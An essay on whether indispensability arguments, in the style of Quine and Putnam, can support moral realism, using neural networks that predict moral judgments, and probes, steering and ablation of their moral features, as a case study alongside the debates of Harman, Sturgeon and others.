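# Indispensability arguments for moral facts and the use of moral features in predicting human behavior

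## Moral facts, moral attitudes and networks that predict people

According to an indispensability argument, we should believe in whatever our best theories, or the projects we cannot give up, need. Such arguments became famous in the philosophy of mathematics, where they concern numbers. Philosophers later applied them in metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether moral claims can be true. The arguments can now also be applied to neural networks that predict what people will say and do. Researchers look inside these networks for components that respond to moral distinctions. If a network cannot predict people well without such components, that might be a reason to believe in moral facts, or only a reason to believe that people have moral opinions.

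Suppose a woman on a train takes a purse from a sleeping passenger's bag while other passengers look on. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, receives a description of the scene and correctly predicts that the onlookers will condemn her. Researchers then find a component of the network that becomes active when a description involves a wrongful act. They change the story so that the onlookers know the purse is the woman's own. The component's activity drops, and the network predicts that nobody will object.

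The weakest conclusion one might draw from this predictive success is that people have moral attitudes, which hardly anyone doubted. A stronger conclusion is that these attitudes follow a learnable pattern. Onlookers condemn taking something without consent but not with it, regularly enough that a learner who has seen many cases can predict the next. The strongest conclusion is that the theft was wrong, and would have been wrong even if everyone, including every passenger on the train, had approved of it. This last conclusion is about the theft rather than the passengers, and it is not obvious how success in predicting the passengers could establish it.

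### What moral realism claims

A moral attitude is a person's or group's judgment, feeling or statement that something is right or wrong. A moral fact is what makes a moral claim true. If taking the purse was wrong, then it is a moral fact that it was wrong. This fact is distinct from anyone's belief that it was wrong, much as the time a train left is distinct from a passenger's belief about when it left.

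Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever we think, and we could all be wrong about that. But if it is worth $1000 and we all came to think it worth less, it would be worth less. For a realist, the wrongness of a theft is independent of our opinions in the same way as the diamond's composition.

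According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. Some accounts also require moral facts to be independent of human thought. Without that requirement, a fact about what the passengers' community condemns might itself count as the moral fact in the theft case, and the boldest conclusion would be closer to the others.

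People's attitudes can still matter to morality when moral facts are independent in this sense. *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* by Schechter gives the example of friends who detest strawberry ice cream, whose distaste is part of why it would be better to bring vanilla to their party. According to the realism that Schechter describes, the fundamental moral facts do not depend on us, and they combine with non-moral facts to determine all the other moral facts. So the distress of the purse's owner can help to make the theft wrong, but a realist denies that anyone's opinion makes it wrong to cause such distress for gain.

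Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives the usual account of natural facts as the kind we learn about through scientific methods. A standard simplified example identifies goodness with pleasure. A naturalist might likewise identify the wrongness of the theft with its tendency to cause suffering, or with a more complicated natural property. The identity need not follow from the meanings of the words, just as chemists did not learn that water is H2O by reflecting on the word "water". Non-naturalist realists hold that moral properties exist but are neither identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. This is the most common of several senses of non-naturalism that the encyclopedia's *Moral Non-Naturalism* distinguishes. On this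 view, a complete scientific account of what happened on the train would leave out the fact that it was wrong.

Two rival views reject moral facts of either sort. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state truths but fail to, because someone who calls stealing wrong attributes to it a property that nothing has. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains, get their meaning from those attitudes. Supporters of either view can agree with a realist about every passenger's reaction and how to predict it.

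Most parties to these disputes also accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* opens with the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement matched the first in every non-moral detail, from the method to the consequences, it seems that it could not be right. The two versions of the train scene also fit the principle. Taking the purse is wrong in one and innocent in the other, and the versions also differ in who bought the purse and carried it aboard.

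The principle does not hold in reverse, since two thefts may differ in the colour of the thief's coat and be equally wrong. If *N* stands for everything non-moral about a case and *M* for its moral status, then *M* = *f*(*N*) for some function *f*, and many values of *N* can yield the same *M*. A complete non-moral description of a case therefore fixes its moral status, whether or not anyone can work out what that status is. Supervenience does not explain why a given *N* yields the *M* it does. Philosophers also disagree about how to characterize *N*, since "natural", "non-moral" and "descriptive" each have problems, but the rough idea holds regardless.

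### The form of an indispensability argument

An argument of this family, on the general definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, tries to establish a claim on the ground that the claim is indispensable for certain purposes, and each particular argument has to specify the purpose. For arguments about what exists, the bare form is this:

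1. We are justified in believing in whatever purpose *P* cannot do without.
2. Purpose *P* cannot do without *X*.
3. So we are justified in believing in *X*.

Some versions of the argument conclude that *X* exists, while others conclude, more cautiously, that belief in *X* is justified. Worsnip draws attention to this difference in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*. In either case, the argument's success depends largely on the choice of *P*. A detective novelist needs a murderer, for example, but this doesn't show that a murder took place. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that what *P* requires is some guide to what exists.

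The best-known indispensability argument, named after W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, is that science cannot do without mathematics, so anyone who believes the science should believe the mathematics too. Paseau and Baker put it in roughly these lay terms in *Indispensability*. Many later writers focus on what is indispensable to explanation rather than to science as a whole. A posit, meaning anything whose existence a theory assumes, is explanatorily indispensable when the best explanation of something requires it. Electrons are the usual example. We believe in them because our best explanations of many observations require them.

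Deciding what to do is a different purpose from predicting or explaining. Something is deliberatively indispensable when a person cannot decide what to do without it, and the philosopher David Enoch has argued that deliberation needs truths about what one ought to do. The onlookers on the train are deciding whether to intervene, and are doing very little predicting or explaining. An argument like Enoch's starts from their deliberation.

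The same form of argument applies to prediction. A posit is predictively indispensable when every equally accurate predictor that works within the same limits requires it. The limits matter because a predictor with unlimited data and computing power might track every nerve cell in every passenger and never use a notion such as theft. An actual network has limited memory, data and time, so it has to find a method that needs less of each. Predictive indispensability also differs from explanatory indispensability. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm, perhaps better than anything else on board, but it isn't part of the explanation of the storm.

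### How a language model learns to predict

The most important networks here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. To build one, developers collect a huge amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The passengers saw her take the purse and called her a", it might assign a high probability to "thief" and a low one to "saint".

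At the start of training these probabilities are close to random. The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next in the text. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without bound as *p* approaches 0. The program then adjusts each of the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, by a small amount in the direction that reduces the penalty. It repeats this over a vast number of passages.

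At this stage nobody tells the network which acts are wrong. But people wrote the text, and they often write about thefts, betrayals and broken promises, so to reduce its penalty the network has to get better at predicting what people say about them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes human language as a primary medium through which cultures transmit morality, and regards language models as a way to study whether structured moral representations can arise from language alone. After this first phase, developers usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers often compare a "base" model, which has had only the first phase, with its "instruct" version, which has had both.

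### Features, probes, steering and ablation

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are its activity. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, the activity changes with the text. In the smallest model that Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, each list contains 2,048 numbers. Such a list, *h*, can be treated as a point in 2,048-dimensional space. A direction in that space is an arrow *v* of length one. The product *v*·*h*, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the activity extends along the arrow.

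A moral feature is a direction or component inside a network that responds to moral distinctions in its input. The search for directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes as the idea that networks encode high-level concepts linearly in their activity. Researchers can also find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites each list *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. They then read the passages that activate a given direction most strongly and try to say what those passages have in common.

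A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activity. Reblitz-Richardson's procedure uses pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, matched for length, grammar and topic. An invented example is "She took the old man's wallet" and "She took the old man's order". There are 40 pairs for each of six moral concerns, such as care and fairness, drawn from Moral Foundations Theory in psychology. The network processes each sentence, and the researcher averages its activity over the tokens to get a single list of numbers, *h*. The probe computes a score, *w*·*h* + *b*, from a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. Training on 32 of the pairs adjusts *w* and *b* until moral sentences score high and neutral ones low, and the remaining eight pairs test whether the probe works on new sentences. Scaling *w* to length one gives the direction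 along which the probe separates the two kinds of sentence.

Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a linear probe tests for information that is explicit in the activity, whereas a more elaborate classifier might compute the distinction itself. What the direction represents also depends on which sentences are contrasted. Pairs of moral and neutral sentences yield a direction for moral subject matter, which stories about a generous act and stories about a theft can both activate. To find a direction for wrongness in the train case, a researcher would need pairs that differ in whether the act is wrong.

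A probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Researchers can test this by intervening on the network, for example by steering it, which means adding a direction to its activity while it runs. Yu and colleagues compute a direction *v* by taking the average activity on scenarios that involve one moral concern and subtracting the average activity on contrasting scenarios. They then replace *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where the size of α sets the strength of the change and its sign sets the direction, and observe how the model's answers change. In the train example, researchers would add the "wrongness" direction while the network processes a story about a woman picking up her own purse, and check whether it now predicts that the onlookers will object.

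Ablation means removing a component or direction from a network to see what the network can no longer do. For a direction *v* of length one, the researcher replaces the activity *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*, which deletes the part of *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson mentions an early use of this operation, in which researchers removed a gender direction from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, to reduce bias. In the train case, the researcher would delete the wrongness direction, give the network the original story of the theft, and see whether it still predicts that the passengers will condemn the thief.

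## The Quine–Putnam argument and its conditions

Ablation tests what a network can do without. Philosophers of mathematics have long asked what scientists can do without, and in particular whether they could state their theories if they gave up all reference to numbers. Quine and Putnam argued that they could not, and that this was a reason to believe in numbers. The standard form of the argument, adapted here from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has two premises and a conclusion:

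1. We should believe in all and only the things that our best scientific theories cannot do without.
2. Our best scientific theories cannot do without numbers, sets, functions and other mathematical objects.
3. So we should believe in mathematical objects.

Platonists believe in mathematical objects and usually take them to be abstract, meaning roughly that they have no location and cause nothing. Nominalists deny that there are any such objects. The Quine–Putnam argument starts from observation and experiment and concludes that there are objects no instrument could detect. A non-naturalist about morality might hope to argue for wrongness in the same way.

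Quine began as a nominalist. Paseau and Baker write that in 1947 he and Nelson Goodman tried to rewrite elementary mathematics without referring to numbers. Instead of "2 + 3 = 5", one can say that if there are exactly two suitcases and exactly three handbags, and nothing is both, then there are exactly five things that are one or the other. One can then replace phrases like "exactly two" with "something", "something else" and "nothing further". Quine could not extend the method to more advanced mathematics and reluctantly accepted mathematical objects. Putnam, who stated the argument more precisely in 1971, thought it intellectually dishonest to deny the existence of what one presupposes every day. He later backed away from conclusions about what exists and suggested that he had never endorsed them.

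### What a theory commits us to

To apply the second premise, we need a way to determine which things a theory requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indispensability Argument in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes Quine's procedure. We rewrite the theory in first-order logic, whose basic expressions include "for every *x*" and "there is an *x* such that". Then we ask what the variables must range over for the theory to be true. Quine, whose slogan was "To be is to be a value of a variable", held that anyone who accepts the theory should believe in those things.

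The encyclopedia applies this to Coulomb's law, *F* = *k*|*q*₁*q*₂|/*r*², which gives the force between two particles with charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ at a distance *r*. Rewritten, the law begins "for any two charged particles there is a function such that", and the function maps the charges, the distance and the constant *k* to the force. The law therefore quantifies over functions and numbers as well as particles, meaning that its variables range over all of them. Physicists use the law to study particles, which numbers do not affect, but that made no difference to Quine. He regarded it as double-talk to accept a theory without believing in everything it quantifies over.

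Quine's criterion picks out objects, whereas wrongness would be a property. From "there is a red shirt" and "there is a red hat", first-order logic lets us infer that there is a shirt and a hat, but not that there is a third thing, redness, that they share. Likewise, "there is an act that is a theft and is wrong" commits us to an act but not to an object called wrongness. A moral realist can accept this, because realism requires true moral claims rather than moral objects. It is enough if our best theory includes the sentence about the theft and we cannot replace it with "there is an act that is a theft and that the passengers condemn".

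### Naturalism and holism

Two of Quine's doctrines support the first premise. His naturalism, the view that philosophers have no standpoint prior to science from which to certify or overrule its results, supports the word "only". For example, we should not believe in the transmigration of souls for mystical reasons, but we should believe in it if our best theories came to require it. Confirmational holism, the view that evidence supports or undermines a theory as a whole, supports the word "all".

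Moral realists have a reason to drop "only", because keeping it makes a failure to find moral facts among the requirements of science a reason not to believe in them. Paseau and Baker's version omits it. They know of no contemporary philosopher who thinks we should believe exactly what science endorses, since there may be good evidence about questions science doesn't address, perhaps including what right action consists in. They also think the claim that we should always believe what science endorses is too strong, given that people once took Newtonian mechanics to be definitively true. They treat indispensability to science as a very strong reason for belief, but one that other considerations could outweigh.

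It can also be hard to tell what science endorses. Linguists may find it convenient to treat "Mother Teresa was a good person" as true or false, but Paseau and Baker point out that this does not settle whether science as a whole treats it that way. The same caution applies when researchers label a component of a network "wrongness" for convenience. Still, naturalism does not rule out moral facts from the outset. Penelope Maddy is a naturalist and one of the indispensability argument's leading critics. In *On the question of realism* (2020), a paper on scientific realism, she allows that an empirical study of moral judgment might reveal objective moral facts.

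The way predictions fail supports holism. Suppose an astronomer predicts a planet's position from a law of gravitation *L*, some mathematics *M* and auxiliary assumptions *A* about the telescope and the planet's mass. If *L*, *M* and *A* together imply an observation *O*, and the astronomer does not observe *O*, then at least one of the three is false, but logic does not determine which. If *O* does occur, a holist takes it as evidence for all three, including the mathematics. Quine (1951) went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, holding that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science.

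In the same paper Quine describes science as ultimately a tool for predicting future experience from past experience. He believes in physical objects and not in Homer's gods, but he regards both as posits, and thinks physical objects are superior because they have done more to make experience manageable. He regards mathematical objects as posits of the same kind. Quine's own argument is therefore close to an argument from predictive success, in which we have reason to believe in a posit because it simplifies the system we use to predict. That makes it an attractive model for an argument from networks to moral facts, but the objections to it may also apply to that argument.

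### Could physicists do without numbers?

Hartry Field challenged the second premise by trying to do physics without numbers. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a posit is dispensable only if the theory without it is attractive by ordinary scientific standards, such as simplicity and explanatory power. Merely eliminating the posit is not enough. Roughly, a theorem of William Craig's shows that we can remove any chosen part of a theory's vocabulary and still write axioms with all the same consequences in the remaining vocabulary, though the new axioms may be an endless, unilluminating list. If that counted as dispensing with a posit, we could dispense with any posit, including electrons.

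In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Field argued that mathematics can be useful without being true, as long as it is conservative. When we add mathematics *M* to a theory *N* that mentions no mathematical objects, *M* is conservative if every claim that mentions no mathematical objects and follows from *N* and *M* together also follows from *N* alone. Mathematics would then be a shortcut to conclusions we could have reached without it. Field then rewrote a large part of Newton's theory of gravitation to refer to regions of space-time instead of numbers. A mass of 2 kg, for example, becomes a ratio between two regions, one twice as long as the other.

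Critics reply that Field's reconstruction falls far short of rewriting all our best theories. Field also needed either second-order logic, which quantifies over properties, or a formal theory of parts and wholes, and both are controversial. John Burgess adds that reconstructions like Field's are more convoluted than ordinary physics and have no practical advantage over it.

The complaint about complexity may be weaker than it looks. Himelright, in *Reassessing the Explanatory Indispensability Argument*, imagines a couple who wake to find everything outside their house wet. Rain is a much simpler explanation than a truck that drove past spraying water. But if their security camera recorded the truck, the wet ground is no longer a reason to believe that it rained. Bayes' rule gives the general point. For theories *A* and *B* and evidence *E*,

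P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)].

If both theories account for the evidence equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the evidence doesn't change their relative probability. The more complicated theory can then remain more probable if we have good independent reasons to believe its principles. Himelright makes a tentative case that a number-free version of set theory meets this condition. Whether or not it does, a rival to moral explanations that mentions only moral attitudes has a similar advantage, because nearly everyone already believes that people have such attitudes.

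### Using a posit without believing in it

Maddy's objections concern the first premise. She observes that scientists take different attitudes to different parts of the theories they accept, from belief to tolerance to outright rejection. For example, they often assume that water is infinitely deep when they analyse water waves, though none of them believes it.

A defender of the argument can answer that this assumption is dispensable. The speed *c* of a wave of length λ in water of depth *h* satisfies *c*² = (*g*λ/2π) tanh(2π*h*/λ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the tanh term approaches 1 as the water gets deeper. At a depth of half a wavelength the term is already about 0.996, so treating the water as infinitely deep changes the speed by about 0.2 per cent. The idealization simplifies the calculation, and physicists can remove it when they need to. It is less clear that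 they can remove the infinite idealizations in statistical and quantum mechanics that Piccone (2026) examines in *Indispensable Infinities*.

Maddy's other main example, the history of the atom, is harder to answer. Atoms were already part of our best scientific theory before Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century, but Maddy argues that only those experiments fully confirmed their existence. If so, being part of a successful theory was not enough to confirm that atoms existed, and scientists needed evidence for atoms in particular. *Indispensability and Naturalism* (Anderson 2001) reports Mark Colyvan's reply that Maddy relies on an unsatisfactory conception of naturalism. Since Quine regarded philosophy as continuous with science, a Quinean may criticize scientists' attitudes, not only record them. But this does little to answer the example of atoms, because some scientists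 themselves thought the earlier evidence insufficient.

Michael Resnik's reply does not depend on how evidence supports theories. He argues that even if our theories are merely useful, we are justified in using science to explain and predict, and scientists have to take the mathematics to be true to draw conclusions from those theories. A critic can respond that someone who regards the mathematics as also merely useful can make the same derivations.

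In *Mathematics and Indispensability* (1993), Elliott Sober objects that observations never test mathematics. On his view, evidence always favours one hypothesis over another, and an observation *E* favours *H*₁ over *H*₂ when P(*E* | *H*₁) is greater than P(*E* | *H*₂). Rival physical theories share a core of mathematics *M*, so scientists are comparing *H*₁ and *M* with *H*₂ and *M*, and the result is no evidence for *M*. A Quinean might reply that, by the same reasoning, geologists would have no evidence for rocks, since rival theories in geology all assume them. Sober weakens the holism behind the first premise, though he does not claim to have refuted the premise itself. Someone who kept the premise without holism would have to be willing to believe in things for which there is no empirical evidence.

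Moral features differ from numbers in this respect. Researchers can remove a moral feature from a predictor and compare the new version's predictions with the original's, so observations could favour one version over the other.

Joseph Melia grants that scientists may be unable to state their theories without mathematics, but denies that they therefore have to believe in mathematical objects. Someone who says "Everyone in the carriage objected, apart from the man asleep by the door" takes back part of what the first half of the sentence implied, without contradiction. In the same way, a physicist could state a theory using numbers and then add that there are no numbers. On this view, numbers help us state physical facts but play no part in making them hold. For example, we use the number 20 to say how warm a room is, but the room's warmth doesn't depend on the number.

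Philosophers call this the easy road to nominalism because it avoids the work of rewriting physics, which Field attempted. Quine's reply, that this is double-talk, has little force against someone who has already given up holism. A better reply would be to find cases in which mathematics does more than help state the facts.

### Baker's cicadas

Alan Baker and Mark Colyvan developed such a reply, the explanatory indispensability argument. Baker changes the first premise to say that we should believe in anything that plays an indispensable explanatory role in our best scientific theories. The second premise is that mathematical objects play such a role. Roberts gives the reason for the change in *Explanatory Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics and Philosophy of Mathematics*. If a posit only had to appear somewhere in our web of theories, it could be credited with what other posits explain.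 Defenders therefore look for particular explanations in which mathematics itself plays an explanatory role.

Baker's best-known example concerns North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime. Some biologists propose that prime cycles gave the insects an evolutionary advantage by helping them to avoid predators with shorter cycles. Suppose a predator appears every 4 years. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle that meet it once will meet it again at every emergence. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle will meet it only every 52 years, or at one emergence in four. The number of years between meetings for several cycles is as follows:

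| Cicada cycle (years) | 2-year predator | 3-year predator | 4-year predator | 5-year predator | 6-year predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 | 65 | 78 |
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 70 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 85 | 102 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 18 |

In general, cicadas with an *n*-year cycle meet a predator with a *p*-year cycle every *np*/gcd(*n*, *p*) years, where gcd is the greatest common divisor, so they meet it at a fraction gcd(*n*, *p*)/*p* of their emergences. If *n* is prime and *p* is smaller than *n*, then gcd(*n*, *p*) is 1 and the fraction is 1/*p*, the lowest it can be. Some cycles that are not prime also reach this minimum for some predators, as a 15-year cycle does for a 4-year predator. But if *n* is not prime, it has a divisor between 1 and *n*, and a predator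 with a cycle of that length could be present at every emergence.

Nominalists may object that the number theory is only standing in for biological facts about how long the cycles last. Anyone can lay 13-inch rods end to end beside a row of 4-inch rods and see that the joints first line up at 52 inches. Whether this explanation is as good as the number-theoretic one depends on what makes an explanation good. Roberts proposes that a good explanation picks out the features that matter and extends to relevantly similar cases.

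Roberts illustrates this with sticks thrown spinning into the air. At any moment, more of them will be close to horizontal than close to vertical. A list of the forces on each stick could explain this, but it wouldn't explain the next throw. The geometrical explanation is that there are more ways for a stick to be nearly horizontal, and it applies to any such throw. If every direction is equally likely, half the sticks will lie within 30 degrees of horizontal and only about 13 per cent within 30 degrees of vertical. Likewise, the rods show what happens with cycles of 13 and 4 years, while the theorem about primes covers every prime cycle paired with any shorter cycle.

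Baker (2016), in *Parsimony and inference to the best mathematical explanation*, adds that stronger mathematics can reduce the number of assumptions the cicada explanation needs about concrete things. A nominalist who wants the more economical explanation must also accept the mathematics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, Baker's version of the argument provides no way to determine what an explanation commits us to. If we determine this by applying Quine's criterion to the theory behind the explanation, the new argument is no improvement on the old one. The cicada example better supports the requirement that posits help explain something than the belief that numbers exist.

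In *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics* (2016), a reply to critics of his own argument, Enoch maintains that indispensability arguments do not need holism as a premise. He also finds several possible counterparts in metaethics to the easy road, so a moral realist who gives up holism still needs an answer to Melia.

### Conditions for an argument about morality

An argument for moral facts on this model has to meet four conditions:

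1. It must start from a theory that we accept as at least approximately true. A method of prediction that merely works is not enough, and it is a further question whether a trained network counts as a theory.
2. Accepting the theory must commit us to moral facts. A theory about what people condemn carries no such commitment, even if those who state it use the word "wrong" as shorthand.
3. There must be no equally good theory without moral facts. Given supervenience, one could in principle replace every mention of an act's moral status with a non-moral description, though the description might be endless. Moral facts are in that sense always eliminable, and what has to be shown is that every theory without them is worse.
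4. The moral facts must do more than help us to state or keep track of other facts. On Baker's version they must explain something, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that they do not help to explain any of our observations.

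## Whether moral facts explain what people think and do

In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman compared two immediate judgments. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children set a cat on fire, and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. To explain the physicist's judgment, it is reasonable to suppose that there really was a proton, which caused the trail she saw. To explain the onlooker's judgment, we have to suppose that there were children, a cat and a fire, and that the onlooker has a certain moral sensibility, perhaps from upbringing. We do not seem to need to also assume that the act really was wrong.

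Harman accepts that people can see that an act is wrong. He thinks all observation depends on theory, so a person with moral views can see wrongness much as a person with the concept of a child can see children. But "observation" can mean either what someone observes or the event of their observing it. The principle that it is wrong to cause unnecessary suffering might explain why burning the cat is wrong, but Harman denies that it helps explain why the onlooker thinks so.

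The wrongness of burning the cat might explain what the children do if they burn it precisely because it is wrong. Harman replies that their belief that it is wrong explains what they do, and that its actual wrongness seems irrelevant. He also contrasts morality with mathematics. Numbers cannot affect our senses either, but physicists use them to explain what they observe, whereas in Harman's view nobody ever needs moral principles to explain an observation.

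*The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
2. The best explanation of a non-moral fact never includes a moral fact.
3. No non-moral fact ever entails a moral fact.
4. So we cannot have evidence for any moral facts.
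5. So there are no moral facts.

The step from 4 to 5 is doubtful, since a lack of evidence for something does not show that it doesn't exist. Harman himself concluded only that we must take seriously nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts. Given supervenience, a complete non-moral description of an act fixes, and in that sense entails, whether the act is wrong. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to mean that nobody could deduce the act's wrongness from the description by logic and the meanings of words alone.

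Harman allows that his challenge could be met if moral facts reduce to facts that explain what we observe. Facts about the average American, for example, never explain what we observe of any particular American, but we have evidence for them because we can define them in terms of facts about individual Americans. Schechter gives the example of a naturalist who identifies rightness with maximizing the satisfaction of preferences. Preferences explain a great deal, so this naturalist can answer Harman without showing that rightness explains anything more. Harman objects that nobody has a precise reduction of this kind. His challenge is therefore hardest for non-naturalists, who hold that no such reduction exists.

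Elizabeth Tropman has argued that Harman's demand that moral facts explain moral beliefs is misconceived. In her view, the demand makes sense only if we already consider those beliefs credible, and their credibility is the point at issue. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, defends the demand on the grounds that it asks for an explanation of why someone holds a belief, which is a natural fact about her mind, and not of why the belief is true. A doctor can ask why a patient believes that someone is following him without first deciding whether to trust him. If the best explanation includes an actual follower, the belief becomes more credible.

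### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts often do explain what people think and do. He proposed a test, described in the course notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, on which an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would still have obtained had the assumption been false. Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and asks what would have happened if they had been different. He argues that if Hitler had not been depraved, he would never have ordered the murder of the Jews, and we would not have thought him depraved. Similarly, if the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been burning a cat for fun, and the onlooker would probably not have condemned them.

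Some judgments fail the test. A person who hates children and thinks any children enjoying themselves must be up to no good would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of the act plays no part in explaining the judgment.

But supervenience makes the test easy to pass. *Moral Supervenience* (2013), a blog post, observes that there could not be a world just like ours except that Hitler was virtuous. To imagine him without his depravity, we have to imagine him without his racism, paranoia and self-aggrandizement, and their absence is enough to explain why he would have acted differently. Let *M* = *f*(*N*) be the act's moral status, as before, and let *J* = *g*(*N*) be an onlooker's judgment, where *g* depends on the onlooker's upbringing. *M* plays no part in producing *J*, but we cannot change *M* without changing *N*. If *f* and *g* depend on many of the same features,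 a change in *N* that alters *M* will usually alter *J* as well.

Properties that do not explain an effect can pass the test for the same reason. Suppose a glowing poker burns a woman's hand. If it had not been glowing, it would have been cooler and would not have burned her, but the heat burned her, not the glow. Or suppose someone holds that cruelty necessarily displeases Zeus. If burning the cat had not displeased Zeus, it would not have been cruel, and the onlooker would not have condemned it. Anyone who assumes that Zeus exists must therefore allow that his displeasure passes the test. Since Sturgeon also starts by assuming that moral facts exist, passing the test cannot show that they do.

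Harman may instead have been asking whether the onlooker would still have condemned the children's act if it had not been wrong but every non-moral fact had been the same. Sturgeon grants that the onlooker would have, but replies that protons fail the same test. If physicists' theories were badly mistaken and vapour trails did not indicate protons, a physicist trained in those theories would still have thought she saw a proton. Moral facts and protons both pass on the first reading of Harman's question and fail on the second, so Sturgeon concludes that Harman has not found a special problem for ethics.

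The comparison with protons is imperfect. Other particles also leave trails, but physicists can test whether a proton made one by applying a magnetic field and measuring how the trail bends. If supervenience is true, nobody can test for wrongness in a similar way, because two acts that are alike in every non-moral respect can't differ in whether they are wrong. There is also a detailed account of how protons lead physicists to believe in protons, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, a similar account for moral facts is hard to give without reducing them to something else.

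Sturgeon's reply works better for naturalists like him. If depravity consists in traits such as racism and a lust for power, it explains Hitler's orders because those traits do, and is not just a by-product of them. Non-naturalists cannot say this. According to Schechter, they will probably treat "he did it because he was depraved" as shorthand for an explanation that cites the natural traits that go with depravity.

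### Injustice, unrest and the end of slavery

Harman explained the children's behaviour by their belief that burning the cat was wrong. A better example for the realist would be a moral property that has effects without anyone judging that it is present. David Brink's example is the unrest in South Africa before 1990, which he originally attributed to racial oppression. *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* (Sinclair 2011) quotes the passage with "injustice" in place of "racial oppression". The substitution matters because one can describe much of racial oppression without moral terms. The state denied most people the vote, and restricted where they could live and work, because of their race. Those facts could explain the protests even if injustice were not a further fact.

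Such unrest has at least three rival explanations. The simplest is that hardship causes it, but people often endure droughts without rebelling against anyone. A better explanation is that people oppose arrangements that damage their interests when they think those arrangements can be changed by their efforts. The third is that people protest when they believe that others are treating them unjustly. This belief can be false, as when landowners riot over a fair tax that they regard as robbery. Conversely, an unjust custom may cause no unrest for centuries if even its victims regard it as natural. In both cases, unrest depends on what people believe about the arrangement, not on whether it is just.

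Sinclair offers two replies to the explanation from perceived injustice. First, he says that injustice may provoke violence even among people who have no concept of justice. But such people are presumably reacting to hunger, beatings or confinement, which the explanation from interests already covers. Second, he says that if injustice helps to explain why people perceive injustice, it is still part of the explanation of the unrest. That is correct, but it leaves open whether injustice does help to explain their perceptions, which is the question Harman raised about the cat.

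*Arguing about moral causation* (Baysan 2024) discusses a more recent example. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran local branches, for shortfalls that its faulty accounting software had produced. The prosecutions began around 1999, but public outrage was greatest in January 2024, after a television drama about them. It is natural to say that the unjust treatment caused the outrage, but the treatment had been unjust for more than twenty years, and the change was in how many people knew and cared about it. A convincing drama about an invented injustice might have provoked similar anger, at least until viewers learned it was invented.

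Sturgeon takes examples like this to support naturalism, since it is hard to see how moral properties could affect the natural world unless they were natural themselves. Baysan argues that this argument fails. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, also maintains that non-naturalists should stay open to moral properties having causal effects. If Baysan and Majors are right, non-naturalists can appeal to these examples too, but they still have to show that the injustice was one of the causes.

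Peter Railton's account avoids the competition between injustice and interests by identifying moral rightness with a fact about interests. He holds that the morally best option is the one that is rational from a social point of view, roughly the one that would best serve everyone's interests, counted equally. People whose interests a society neglects tend to form common values and act together, and so press the society to make its practices more socially rational. Leiter (2001) replies in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* that Railton has to defend his definition of rightness, which Kantians among others will reject, and show that it improves the explanation. A sociologist could accept Railton's claims about how neglected groups behave, reject the definition, and still predict the same unrest.

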